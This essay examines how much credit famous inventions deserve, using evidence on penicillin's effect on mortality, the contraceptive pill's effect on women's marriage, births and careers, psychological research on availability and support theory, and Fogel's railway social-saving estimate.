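The people who improved production were probably easier to replace than one would guess from their results. Three American companies had done some research on penicillin before Florey arrived. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that researchers in the Netherlands used their own production methods during the war and put penicillin on the market in 1946. Without the work in Peoria, patients would probably still have got the drug, but later and at a higher price.

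### How far deaths had already fallen

Infectious diseases caused 32% of American deaths in 1900 and 5% in 1960. Cutler and Meara (2001), in *Changes in the Age Distribution of Mortality Over the 20th Century*, found that the death rate from them fell by 3.2% a year from 1900 to 1940, and by 5.7% a year from 1940 to 1960. If we set the rate in 1900 at 100, then

rate in 1940 ≈ 100 × 0.968⁴⁰ ≈ 27
rate in 1960 ≈ 27 × 0.943²⁰ ≈ 8

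So 73 of the 92 points (about 79% of the fall) came before any patient had received purified penicillin. On a logarithmic scale the share is only 53%, because the later decline was proportionally faster, but the 79% figure is the better guide to lives saved. The leading explanations for the early decline are better nutrition, which helped people resist infection, and public health measures such as clean water, which stopped diseases from spreading.

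The physician Thomas McKeown made this pattern well known in the 1970s. McKinlay and McKinlay (1977) opened *The Questionable Contribution of Medical Measures to the Decline of Mortality* with a quotation about how easy it is to believe that one can empty the ocean when the tide is going out. They argued from American data that specific medical measures and the expansion of services explained only a fraction of the decline in mortality since 1900.

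If most of the fall in deaths from a disease happened before doctors could treat it, the treatment can't have caused most of the fall. This reasoning is sound, but here too the share of the fall that came before treatment depends on the period measured. If the American figures had begun in 1930, with the same steady rate of decline, only about 36% of the fall to 1960 would have come before 1940. Penicillin would look far more important, although it would have saved the same people. The dates also don't show what would have happened after 1940 without the drugs.

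Other researchers have tried to answer that second question. Mackenbach and Looman (1988), in *Secular Trends of Infectious Disease Mortality in the Netherlands*, fitted trend lines to deaths from 21 infectious diseases and looked for either a sharp drop or a faster decline when antibiotics arrived. They found possible sharp drops for many. Cutler and Meara used diarrhoeal diseases as a comparison group. These diseases respond to food and sanitation, as pneumonia and influenza do, but they are largely viral, so antibiotics don't help much. Between 1915–1935 and 1945–1965, the yearly decline in diarrhoeal deaths slowed by 3.3 percentage points, while the decline in pneumonia and influenza deaths sped up by 0.5 points. The difference, 3.8 points a year, is a rough estimate of the effect of sulfa drugs and penicillin on pneumonia and influenza deaths. It may be too high, because diarrhoeal deaths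 had already fallen a long way, leaving fewer to prevent.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened without antibiotics. If infectious deaths had kept falling at 3.2% a year after 1940, the rate in 1960 would have been 14 instead of 8. If the decline had instead slowed by as much as it did for diarrhoeal disease, it would have almost stopped, leaving the rate near 27. So antibiotics, together with anything else that changed after 1940, might account for between 6 and 19 of the 92 points. That would be a large effect for a few drugs, but a minority of the total either way.

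Some of the credit given to penicillin belongs to sulfa drugs, synthetic chemicals that fight bacteria, which American doctors began using in the late 1930s. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith, 2010) estimates their effect between 1937 and 1943, when hardly any civilians could get penicillin. By its estimates, sulfa drugs cut deaths from pneumonia by 17 to 32%, deaths of mothers in childbirth by 24 to 36%, and deaths from scarlet fever by 52 to 65%, and added 0.4 to 0.7 years to American life expectancy. The American Chemical Society account is therefore wrong to state that pneumonia had no effective treatment before penicillin.

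Life expectancy rose by about 16 years between 1900 and 1940 and by about six between 1940 and 1960. The half-year gain from sulfa drugs is large for one group of drugs, but small beside the gains from all the earlier changes. Sulfa drugs also reduce penicillin's counterfactual contribution, because they would have saved some of the patients whom penicillin saved.

Doctors in the 1940s had good reason to be amazed by penicillin. *The future of antibiotics* estimates that antibiotics save an extra 25 out of every 100 patients with ordinary pneumonia, and an extra 75 out of 100 with endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. It quotes a witness who remembered when "we could not save lives, or hardly any lives". But doctors saw only the people who had caught a disease. A country's death rate also depends on how many people catch it, and that number had been falling for decades for reasons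 that weren't visible at the bedside.

### Syphilis in the United States

Syphilis is a promising place to look for a sudden change caused by penicillin, because the drug quickly became the preferred treatment. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020), part of the group's wider search for such changes, found none in American cases or deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths eventually fell by 98%, but gradually. The largest departure from the trend was equal to five years of progress and came in about 1940, when American companies had not yet made enough penicillin for ten patients. AI Impacts found this odd, and the only other cause it could identify was a national campaign of education, testing and clinics that began in 1938.

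Reported syphilis cases fell by about 80% in 15 years. The biggest change came in 1944 and equalled four years of progress at the earlier rate, but these records begin only in 1941, so there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with. Syphilis can take decades to kill, so even a perfect cure that reached everyone overnight would have lowered the death rate gradually.

A better test might be to compare the drug with what doctors used before it. The older treatment combined arsenic and bismuth, took about a year of injections, and had serious toxic effects. It reportedly cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it, but perhaps only a quarter received enough to be cured. Early courses of penicillin took about eight days, nearly everyone could finish them, and they succeeded in about 85% of cases. The share of all patients cured is the share who finish multiplied by the share of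 finishers who are cured:

arsenic and bismuth: 0.25 × 0.90 ≈ 0.23
penicillin: 1.00 × 0.85 = 0.85

By this measure penicillin was nearly four times as good, although it was no better for a patient who finished the course. Grace estimated that penicillin could be worth thirty years of progress or more if the improvement was really this large and little had changed since the first arsenic drug appeared about thirty years earlier. But the 2020 study found that penicillin wasn't clearly out of line with the trend, because the arsenic drugs had themselves been a huge advance on mercury, which poisoned many patients and may not have worked.

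The figure of one quarter is also uncertain. Untreated syphilis killed between 8% and 58% of patients, and Grace found it puzzling that so many people would abandon a cure. Some of them may have been cured by less than the official minimum treatment, in which case the fourfold advantage is overstated. AI Impacts didn't check whether the success rates for the two treatments used the same definition of a cure. So deaths and cases didn't change suddenly, but the chance that a person who went to a doctor would be cured may well have jumped.

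### Italy after 1947

The best evidence for a sudden effect comes from Italy. Small amounts of penicillin arrived through United Nations aid in 1945 and 1946, and a black market developed. In 1947 an Italian company began selling antibiotics, and patients could get penicillin free if a doctor requested it. *Technological Progress and Health Convergence* (Alsan, Atella and colleagues, 2019) used this change to estimate the drug's effect.

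They collected deaths by cause for 18 regions from 1924 to 1955. They put 15 causes of death in a group that penicillin could treat and 79 in a group that it couldn't, and left out 15 unclear ones. The second group shows what was happening to health in general. If penicillin worked, deaths in the first group should have fallen by more after 1947. The average death rates per cause, per thousand people, were:

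| Causes of death | 1924–1946 | 1947–1955 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable with penicillin | 0.469 | 0.189 | −0.280 |
| Not treatable with penicillin | 0.237 | 0.217 | −0.020 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.260. After adjusting for region, year, disease and the ages of the population, Alsan and colleagues estimated it at 0.272. They give the fall as 66% in their introduction but as 58% (0.272 divided by 0.469) in their results and conclusion. When they used logarithms, the fall was about 46%. The two groups moved in parallel until 1947, when a gap opened and kept growing.

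The drug also made regional death rates more alike. The spread of regional death rates from treatable diseases narrowed by 68%, which explained 40% of the narrowing in death rates from all causes. This is plausible because penicillin could reach places that other improvements, such as sewers, hadn't. As late as the 1950s, only 52% of private homes in Italy had drinkable water, and only 7% had water, adequate sanitation and electricity.

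Two things could have exaggerated the effect. People whom penicillin saved might soon have died of something else, which would raise deaths in the comparison group. To limit this, Alsan and colleagues also ran the analysis with data ending in 1950, before many of the survivors would have died of other causes. This gave a lower bound of about 0.12, less than half the main estimate. The end of the war might also have reduced infections on its own. Leaving out 1943 to 1945 made little difference, and the effect was slightly larger in regions with fewer war deaths. But the estimate for those regions is identical to the one for regions with high earlier mortality (both 0.287), so they were probably the same regions. If so, this last check can't separate war damage from poor health.

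A more serious problem is that the treatable group includes tuberculosis and typhoid, which penicillin does not cure. TIME's *Medicine T.B* reported that the "wonder drug" that raised hopes for tuberculosis was streptomycin. Some of the 58% is therefore probably due to other antibiotics or other measures against tuberculosis. On the other hand, the comparison group includes diphtheria, which Alsan and colleagues list elsewhere among the diseases that doctors treated with penicillin, and this would hide some of the drug's effect. Tuberculosis killed far more people than diphtheria, so the estimate is more likely too high than too low. The sudden timing is harder to attribute to causes other than penicillin.

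### Whether the two studies conflict

The American and Italian results can both be right because they answer different questions. AI Impacts asked whether one disease departed suddenly from its own past trend. The Italian study tested whether a group of diseases became less deadly, on average over nine years, relative to a comparison group. A 58% fall spread over several years could show up in the Italian comparison without being a sudden departure from trend. It is also quite possible that penicillin did much more for pneumonia than for syphilis, which already had a treatment and killed slowly.

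The countries also received penicillin at different stages of its development. Americans got it while companies were still learning to make it. Supplies went first to the army, then to a few civilians whom other treatments had failed, and reached ordinary pharmacies only in March 1945. Each improvement in production let more people have the drug, so one would expect its benefits there to arrive gradually. Italy began general use after the corn-steep liquor, the cantaloupe mould and the deep tanks had already greatly increased production, so it received the results of several years of American improvements all at once.

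Italy's experience supports this reading. Penicillin was in the country for two years before 1947, but in small quantities, and the study found no clear drop in deaths until the supply grew. A poor country recovering from a war could hardly have given the drug away at the American price of 1943. The Italian result is therefore good evidence of what cheap penicillin did when people adopted it. We can't use it to divide the credit among Fleming, Oxford and the people who made the drug cheap, because the benefit depended on all of them.

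The data support penicillin's reputation for saving many patients whom doctors had struggled to save, and for doing so quickly once there was enough of it. They don't show that it was the main reason deaths from infection fell, at least in the United States, where most of the fall came before penicillin. The strongest case for its fame is probably its influence on later medicine. The review article *Penicillin* (2011) argues that no medicine has had a greater effect, partly because its production methods became the basis for making every later antibiotic and a model for making anticancer drugs and industrial enzymes. But those methods came largely from Peoria and the drug companies, so although they are a good reason to admire penicillin, they don't justify giving most of the credit to what Fleming saw in 1928.

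## What the contraceptive pill changed

The contraceptive pill is credited with broader changes than penicillin, and they are harder to measure than deaths from the diseases penicillin treats. The Economist named the pill the greatest advance in science and technology of the twentieth century, and Harvard Magazine's *Prosperity and the Pill* (2001) suggested that few would dispute its role in setting off the sexual revolution. The popular claim is that the pill, which American regulators approved as a contraceptive in 1960, let women put off marriage and children and so made long careers practical.

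The timing of changes in women's education and marriage roughly fits the spread of the pill. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) reports that women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. Almost half of the female college graduates born in 1950 married before they were 23, compared with fewer than 30% of those born in 1957.

The pill came from several people's work. By 1937 researchers knew that the hormone progesterone inhibits ovulation. In 1951 and 1952, chemists at two rival companies, Syntex and Searle, made similar compounds that act like progesterone. The heiress Katherine McCormick paid for the biologist Gregory Pincus to develop a contraceptive, and he and John Rock tested both compounds. Searle's version, Enovid, won approval first, but Syntex was selling a contraceptive by 1964. Without Searle, women would probably have had a similar pill a few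 years later.

The pill was a large advance on the alternatives. By the figures Goldin and Katz use, about 3% of women on the pill become pregnant in a year with typical use, compared with 12% for condoms and 20% for diaphragms. Later improvements mostly made it safer. British doctors reported blood clots in users in 1961, and by 1970 American regulators required a leaflet about health risks in every packet. The first pill contained several times as much oestrogen as most pills do now. Manufacturers cut the dose over the following decades, which lowered the risk of clots, but few people could name any of the safer versions.

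### Separating the pill from everything else

National trends can't show how much the pill delayed marriage or helped women into careers, because any of several other changes could have had the same effects. Congress banned unequal pay for women in 1963, job discrimination by sex in 1964, and sex discrimination in federally funded education in 1972. Abortion became legal in a few states around 1970 and throughout the country in 1973. The women's movement grew, and household appliances reduced the work of running a home.

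Differences in state law let economists separate them. In 1960, an unmarried woman under 21 usually needed a parent's consent to get the pill. States dropped this requirement at different dates, often for reasons unrelated to the pill. The army could draft men at 18, but they couldn't vote until 21, and anger about this during the Vietnam War led most states to lower the age of legal adulthood, which also let women of 18 get the pill without a parent's consent. Bailey (2006), in *More Power to the Pill*, tested 24 features of the states in 1960, such as women's wages and ownership of washing machines, and found that only the share of Catholics predicted when states changed their laws.

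Researchers can therefore compare the states as the Italian study of penicillin compared two groups of diseases. If the share of women marrying before 23 falls by 7 percentage points in states that gave access and by 5 points elsewhere, the estimated effect is 2 points. Researchers attribute the other 5 points to changes that happened everywhere, including the women's movement, federal law and any effect the pill had on women in every state. The method can detect only the effect of getting the pill earlier, for example at 18 instead of at 21 or on marriage.

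### The early findings and a correction

Goldin and Katz found that laws giving minors access to the pill lowered the share of female college graduates who married before 23 by about 2 points, or 3 points for women who had access by 17. The share was 8.7 points lower among women born in 1950–1954 than among those born in the 1940s, so the laws could explain roughly a quarter to a third of the difference.

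Goldin and Katz's career result has weaker evidence behind it, because it compares women born in different years across the whole country, and anything else that affected the same generation could produce the same pattern. Among college graduates, use of the pill before age 21 rose from nothing to 35%. They estimated that this explained at least 1.2 points of a 1.7-point rise in the share working as doctors or lawyers (a group that included dentists, vets and judges). They found feminism much harder to rule out than the discrimination laws, which they argued came slightly too late. Women's applications to medical school began rising sharply around 1970, and the government didn't write its rules on equal access to education until 1975.

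Bailey studied a wider group of women and estimated that access to the pill before age 21 cut the chance of a first birth before age 22 by 14 to 18%, raised participation in paid work at ages 26 to 30 by about 8%, and added at least 68 hours of work a year.

The result for births was mostly a mistake. After other researchers asked for her code, Bailey found that she couldn't reproduce the result. She had apparently confused two variables whose names differed only in a digit "1" and a letter "l", and had given a small, unusual group of women 100 times their proper weight. Bailey's *Erratum and Addendum* (2009) reduced the estimated effect from between 7.1 and 9.3 percentage points to between 0.9 and 1.5. The results for work came from a different survey, but she acknowledged that the correction cast doubt on her explanation that women worked more because they had children later. *The Economic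 Benefits of Birth Control and Access to Family Planning*, a report from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, still quotes the original conclusion alongside a finding from 2012.

Bailey still thought the pill had delayed some births. A woman who delays her first child from 18 to 20 has still given birth before 22, so a single cutoff can miss the delay. When Bailey checked each age separately, she found that first births were about 1 point lower at ages 18 to 21, with no clear effect at 15 to 17 or after 22, as one would expect if the laws caused the drop. The effect was larger, at 2 to 2.8 points, for women born before 1950, who were already 21 or about to be when the first states repealed their abortion bans. This is good evidence that abortion doesn't explain the whole effect, provided Bailey had the right dates for the dozen states that changed their laws early.

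### Pill or abortion

The dates of legal access turned out to be a serious problem. Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, found that four earlier studies disagreed about when unmarried teenagers could first get the pill in 35 states. She checked statutes, court rulings and newspaper reports, and her dates differed from Goldin and Katz's for 27 states and from Bailey's for 20. By Bailey's original dates, for example, young women gained access in Maryland in 1967 and in Maine in 1971. *Power of the Pill?* (Deneault 2024), which uses Myers's dates, puts Maine first, with a woman born in 1951 getting access at 18 there but only at 20 in Maryland.

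Myers also separated the pill from abortion more carefully. Goldin and Katz and Bailey had taken account of whether abortion was legal, but not of whether a minor could consent to one herself. States often granted minors both kinds of access at about the same time, so a study that tracks only one of them may credit the pill with the effect of abortion. Myers estimated these changes, in percentage points, compared with states where abortion was illegal:

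| Event before age 19 | Abortion legal, minors needed parental consent | Abortion legal, minors could consent |
|---|---|---|
| First birth | −2.8 | −5.0 |
| First marriage | −4.1 | −5.5 |
| Marriage less than eight months before a first birth | −3.2 | −5.6 |

Myers found no clear effect of the pill on any of the three. When she put her dates into Goldin and Katz's own data, the 2-point effect they had found on marriage fell to practically zero. *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers 2017), the published version of her paper, reaches the same conclusion. According to figures quoted from it in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2017), access to abortion reduced first births before 19 by 34% and first marriages by 19%.

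It may seem odd that such a reliable contraceptive didn't reduce teenage births. Myers offers a rough calculation, in which the share of young women who become pregnant is the share who have had sex by 18 multiplied by the chance of pregnancy in the first year of doing so:

born in 1945: 0.31 × 0.63 ≈ 0.20
born in 1955: 0.47 × 0.49 ≈ 0.23

Sex became less likely to lead to pregnancy, but more young women were having it. Some women on the pill would otherwise have used condoms. If attitudes to sex would have changed as much without the pill, then about 30% of the younger group would have become pregnant (0.47 × 0.63), and the pill prevented many pregnancies. But then one would expect fewer births in the states that gave access early, and Myers mostly didn't find that.

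Many women travelled for abortions, and 42% of legal abortions in 1971 were for women from another state. Myers therefore repeated the analysis using only states that had legalised abortion early or were more than 500 miles from the main destinations. In this analysis, the one exception in her results, access to the pill lowered first births before 19 by 2.4 points, while access to abortion lowered them by 6.4. So the pill may well have mattered for young women who couldn't easily get an abortion. It made less difference for those who could, because abortion was partly a substitute.

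### Education and earnings

Deneault asked whether early access to the pill helped women finish college. Using Myers's dates and the usual statistical method, she found that it raised the share of women with a degree by half a percentage point, an increase of about 2%. But that method can mislead when states change their laws at different times, because it partly compares late states with early ones where the effect may still be growing. When she used newer methods that avoid such comparisons, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. She also found no consistent effect on whether women chose male-dominated subjects.

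She doesn't rule out an effect, because the newer methods are imprecise. She also suggests that the laws may be a poor test. If researchers can't agree on what a state allowed, teenagers may not have known either. The laws also delayed access to the pill only until age 21.

Other economists think the pill substantially changed women's working lives. Bailey, Hershbein and Miller (2012), in *The Opt-In Revolution?*, found that women with earlier access earned 8% more per hour by age fifty, and estimated that the pill explained 10% of the narrowing of the gender pay gap in the 1980s and 30% in the 1990s. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access* (2019), a review by a research institute on women's policy, acknowledges Myers's challenge but still concludes that the pill increased women's education, work and earnings. It points out that a girl who knows she will be able to choose when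 to have children may plan a longer career, even if she ends up having them at the same age as she would have otherwise.

Expecting to have the pill could plausibly have changed young women's plans, which could explain how the pill raised earnings without delaying births much. But a girl of 16 who expected to get the pill at 21 could have made the same plans in any state. If the effect came through expectations, comparing states would miss most of it, and nobody has a good estimate of its size.

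### Married women and the earlier fall in births

The evidence is stronger for married women, who accounted for over 80% of the fall in American fertility during the 1960s. *Momma's Got the Pill* (Bailey 2009) uses a different set of laws, the bans on selling contraceptives that 24 states still had from nineteenth-century campaigns against obscenity. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, and other states then loosened their laws. Before the ruling, married women in states with sales bans were 25 to 30% less likely to have used the pill than women elsewhere in the same region, but about equally likely to have used some form of contraception.

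Between 1957, when Enovid went on sale as a treatment for menstrual disorders, and 1965, the gap in birth rates between the two groups of states grew by about 8 births per thousand women of childbearing age. Roughly half of this increase disappeared soon after the ruling. It is hard to see how the women's movement or household appliances could explain this timing.

Bailey also made a rough national estimate. Births per thousand married women fell from 163 in 1956 to 131 in 1966. She calculated that the 1966 figure would have been 144 if contraception had kept failing as often as it did in 1955. By that estimate, the pill would account for 13 of the 32 points, or about 40% of the fall. The true share may be lower, because without the pill some couples would have used other methods more carefully.

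Birth rates had also been falling for decades before the pill. They dropped sharply in the 1920s, and the baby boom interrupted the decline from about 1940 to 1957. Enovid arrived as the boom peaked, when births might have been about to fall anyway. The economist Gary Becker concluded that the pill had "probably not been a major cause" of the later drop, while the demographer Charles Westoff credited better birth control with the entire fall in marital births during the 1960s. Bailey's estimate of 40% lies between these views, but it covers only ten years. The pill's share of the decline since 1920 would be much smaller.

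### What the birth and marriage figures leave out

Most of these studies measure when women married, gave birth or worked, but the pill also gave women more control over their own lives. A woman could take it without her partner's cooperation or even knowledge. A woman who would have avoided pregnancy with condoms anyway could stop worrying, but birth records don't show that benefit. Before the laws changed, some single women pretended to be engaged so that a doctor would prescribe the pill, which suggests they valued it a great deal.

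We also learn little from the comparisons of consent laws about single women over 21, who could already get the pill in most states. The comparisons don't measure the benefit of the later, safer pills either, since the women studied came of age when doses were higher. Bailey suggests that fears about safety may have reduced demand among young women in the 1970s.

There may be no single answer to whether the pill or the law gave young women control over childbearing. A 19-year-old in 1965 gained little from a pill that no doctor would prescribe to her, and legal access to contraceptives would have helped her less if the only ones available were condoms and diaphragms. The studies of consent laws all measure what happened when states let young women use a pill that was already on sale, so even their most favourable results are as much evidence about adoption as about the invention. If Myers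 is right, the larger change in early marriage and motherhood came from abortion, an old procedure that courts and legislatures made legal. The pill is easier to name than dozens of changes in state law, which may be part of why it gets the credit.

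## Why single inventions come to mind first

People who overrate a famous invention may forget most of the other improvements, or they may know about them and still give the invention too much credit for the result. Psychologists have studied both mistakes, though mostly with celebrities, illnesses and conversations rather than technologies.

### Fame and memory

Availability means judging how common or important something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable.

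Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested whether fame has this effect. They played volunteers a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other. One group of listeners wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. A second group judged whether the list had more men or more women. Of these 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

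Since 19 and 20 are almost equal, the experiment shows only that fame can tip a close judgement, not that one famous invention could outweigh a thousand obscure changes. Research on causes of death found much larger errors. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They estimated that accidents and disease each killed about 89,000 people a year, but disease killed about 15 times as many people as accidents did. They also thought that homicide killed nearly four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes killed twice as many as homicide.

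The causes of death that people underestimated tended to be undramatic, kill one person at a time and be common in non-fatal form. Small technical improvements are similarly dull, and most change very little. But people did usually know which causes of death were the most and least common, so availability only partly distorted their judgement. Slovic and colleagues also found that the errors resembled the pattern of newspaper coverage, although later research has found weaker evidence for that link.

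Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggests why a name helps so much. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. People can search their memory more easily for words that begin with K than for words with K as the third letter. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

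An invention's name probably helps people recall it, much as a first letter helps them recall a word. Someone who hears "penicillin" can recall Fleming, the holiday and the mouldy dish. The additive that stopped the tanks from foaming has no well-known name or date, so most people have no cue to recall it by, even if they once read about it. Stories also make inventions easier to remember. Fiona Godlee, the editor of the medical journal BMJ, wrote in the foreword to its *Medical Milestones* (2007) that all 15 advances in the collection made good stories, with elements such as luck, ambition and a race to publish. It would be hard to write such a story about forty small changes to a refinery.

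The volunteers in these experiments judged how many names, words or deaths there were. Applying the results to inventions takes a further assumption, because judging progress means deciding how much each step mattered. The most memorable step may really have been the largest.

### What people leave out of a list

Research on incomplete lists suggests that people who remember only the invention would reserve too little credit for "all other improvements", even if they tried to allow for what they had forgotten.

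Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out a general theory of such errors in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. If either A or B must be true, then

judged probability of A = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

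According to the theory, a category also usually gains support when someone lists its parts, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking. Suppose a famous breakthrough has a support of 6 and "all other improvements" has a support of 4. If people divide credit as they divide probability, the breakthrough gets 60%. If someone then replaces "all other improvements" with "better materials, cheaper production, more skilled operators and easier repairs", and support for these improvements rises to 9, the breakthrough's share falls to 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about the technology's performance.

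In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found that doctors also judged diagnoses less likely when they were not named. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put 50% on the last. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They put 69% on those three and "none of the above" combined, which should have matched the first group's 50% because it covered the same possibilities. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

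The longer list may simply have reminded doctors of appendicitis, but forgetting is a less likely explanation for the results of a second experiment. Each of 52 experienced doctors estimated the chance of one outcome for a man who had just had a heart attack: dying in hospital, surviving for less than a year, surviving for one to ten years, or surviving for longer. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The doctors must have known that patients survive for different lengths of time, so drawing attention to one outcome seems to have been enough to raise their estimate of its likelihood. If the same is true of technology, an engineer who knows about the small improvements could still underrate them when a question mentions only the breakthrough.

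The total of 164% is an error because the patient could have only one of the four outcomes, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Credit for technology can overlap, as it does for the laser and glass fibre, so a total above 100% wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. To test for the same error with technology, a researcher would have to ask people what share of a measured gain came from each invention.

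The best-known experiment on missing items did involve a machine. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw diagrams with three of the six branches missing. Anyone who noticed the omission should have moved the missing share into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the results, including those for a group of professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

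| Group and missing branches | "Other" with full diagram | "Other" with branches missing | Correct "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

"Correct" here means consistent with what similar people said when they saw the full diagram. The first group of students should have added 39 points to "other" but added only about 6, or 16% of the right amount. The second group added 28% of the right amount. Most of the missing share went to the branches still on the page. In the first group, for example, the battery's share of failures rose from 26% to 43%.

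Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made 41% of the necessary adjustment, although the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches but still didn't adjust fully. We therefore expect specialists to give small improvements more credit than the public does, but not enough.

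The experiment tested judgments about why a machine fails, and people may judge progress differently. But a popular history of penicillin is much like a diagram with missing branches. It mentions Fleming and perhaps the Oxford researchers, but omits corn-steep liquor and deep tanks. If readers behave like the students, they will give most of the missing credit to the people the history mentions.

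Tracing the earlier research behind a breakthrough can take a lot of work. Comroe and Dripps did this for heart and lung medicine in a 1976 study, which the journalist Geoff Watts describes in *Medical Milestones*. They started with ten major clinical advances and traced them back to 137 bodies of knowledge and about 2,500 important scientific reports. Many people would say that Willem Einthoven invented the electrocardiograph, which records the heart's electrical activity, in 1903. Comroe and Dripps found more than 40 reports that were essential to its development, dating from 1660 to 1967. They wanted to persuade governments to spend more on basic research, which gave them a reason to look for long chains of earlier work. They also counted reports without measuring how much each one contributed, so Einthoven's could still have been by far the most important.

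But adding items to a list doesn't necessarily make people's judgements more accurate. Fischhoff and colleagues found that extra detail in the diagram had little effect, but *Fault Trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when it was shown as two separate branches. If a researcher asks people to divide 100 points among causes of progress, the results could therefore depend heavily on how the list divides those causes. If the list had one line for penicillin's discovery and six for changes in production, production would probably get a large share of the points. If the researcher instead split the discovery into Fleming's observation, his experiments and the Oxford purification, the discovery would gain points. A convincing test of visibility bias would have to try several versions of the list.

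Listing the parts can backfire. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that more detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They suggest that longer descriptions are harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. Other researchers have found that a category loses support when the listed examples are weak. A list of forty minor modifications to a pump might well have this effect. Support theory gives a good reason to expect people to undervalue "all other improvements", but listing those improvements may not solve the problem.

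### How attention turns into credit

Taylor and Fiske's seating experiments, published in 1975, suggest that people can know about every contribution and still credit the most noticeable one. Two men working with the researchers held a scripted conversation while volunteers sat around them. Volunteers who could see both faces thought the men were equally influential. Those who faced only one man thought he was more influential, although everyone heard the same conversation.

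The volunteers in this experiment judged people rather than inventions, and they had little to go on apart from a short conversation. The researchers also decided who sat where, so a man's visibility had nothing to do with his influence, whereas an invention may be visible because it changed a great deal. Taylor and Fiske's result shows that attention alone can lead people to give credit, but we can't assume that this explains most of the credit penicillin gets.

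Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a result was always likely once one knows it, could also affect how people share out credit. In 1975 Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some readers how it had ended, giving different groups different endings, and asked how likely each ending had been. Readers tended to rate whichever ending they had heard as more likely, and most didn't realise that knowing it had influenced them.

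In the 1930s, penicillin did not look certain to become a cheap and plentiful drug, because hardly anyone was trying to make a medicine from it. Now that we know it did, its success may seem inevitable from the moment Fleming noticed the mould, and the people who purified the drug and made the tanks work may seem only to have filled in the details.

But hindsight could just as easily lower the inventor's credit. Many good ideas seem obvious afterwards, and someone who thinks any competent bacteriologist would have discovered penicillin won't give Fleming much credit for it. Hindsight bias leads people to overrate breakthroughs only if they see the later improvements as more inevitable than the breakthrough, and an experiment about a war can't show whether they do.

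### Fogel and the railways

Historians can make a similar mistake about causes. Many once wrote that the United States could not have grown as it did in the nineteenth century without railways. The economist Robert Fogel called this belief the "axiom of indispensability" and attacked it in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Railways carried an enormous amount of freight, and the economy grew quickly as they spread, but neither fact shows what Americans would have done without them.

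Fogel tried to answer that question for 1890 by estimating the railways' social saving:

social saving = cost of moving the same goods without railways − actual cost

Suppose railways carry 10 million tons of grain at $5 a ton, and the best alternative would cost $6 a ton. The social saving is $1 a ton, or $10 million. The railways' revenue of $50 million is irrelevant, because the country would have had to pay for transport anyway.

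Fogel applied this method to farm products. For long journeys between regions, the alternative was mostly boats on rivers, lakes and canals, which were often cheaper than railways. But boats were slow, lost more cargo and were stopped by ice in winter, so merchants would have needed larger stocks. After adding these costs, Fogel estimated that railways saved about 0.6% of national output on long journeys. The saving on shorter journeys was larger, because many farmers without a railway nearby would have had to haul their crops a long way by wagon. He concluded that the total saving was below 3% of national output, and that extra canals and better roads could have reduced it further. If output was growing by 4% a year, a loss of 3% would have set the country back by about nine months.

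Critics objected that Fogel used the prices boat owners charged in 1890, which might have risen if boats had suddenly had to carry most of the railways' freight. They also pointed out that his main estimate left out passengers and all freight other than farm products. And cheap transport may also have changed the economy in ways that a comparison of freight bills misses, for example by letting factories grow larger and serve distant customers. Fogel had one good reply, that his method exaggerates the loss by assuming people would have sent the same goods to the same places at any price. In reality, they would have grown and made more things close to their customers.

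Later research has supported part of his conclusion. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth: A "Market Access" Approach*, estimated that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 60%. That comes to an annual loss of only about 3% of national output, which is close to Fogel's estimate. But they found that his extra canals would have made up for only a small part of the loss. Hornbeck and Rotemberg later studied manufacturing and found that railways had a much larger effect on the whole economy. So Fogel was probably right that farming could have managed without railways at a modest cost, but his 3% isn't a safe estimate of everything they contributed.

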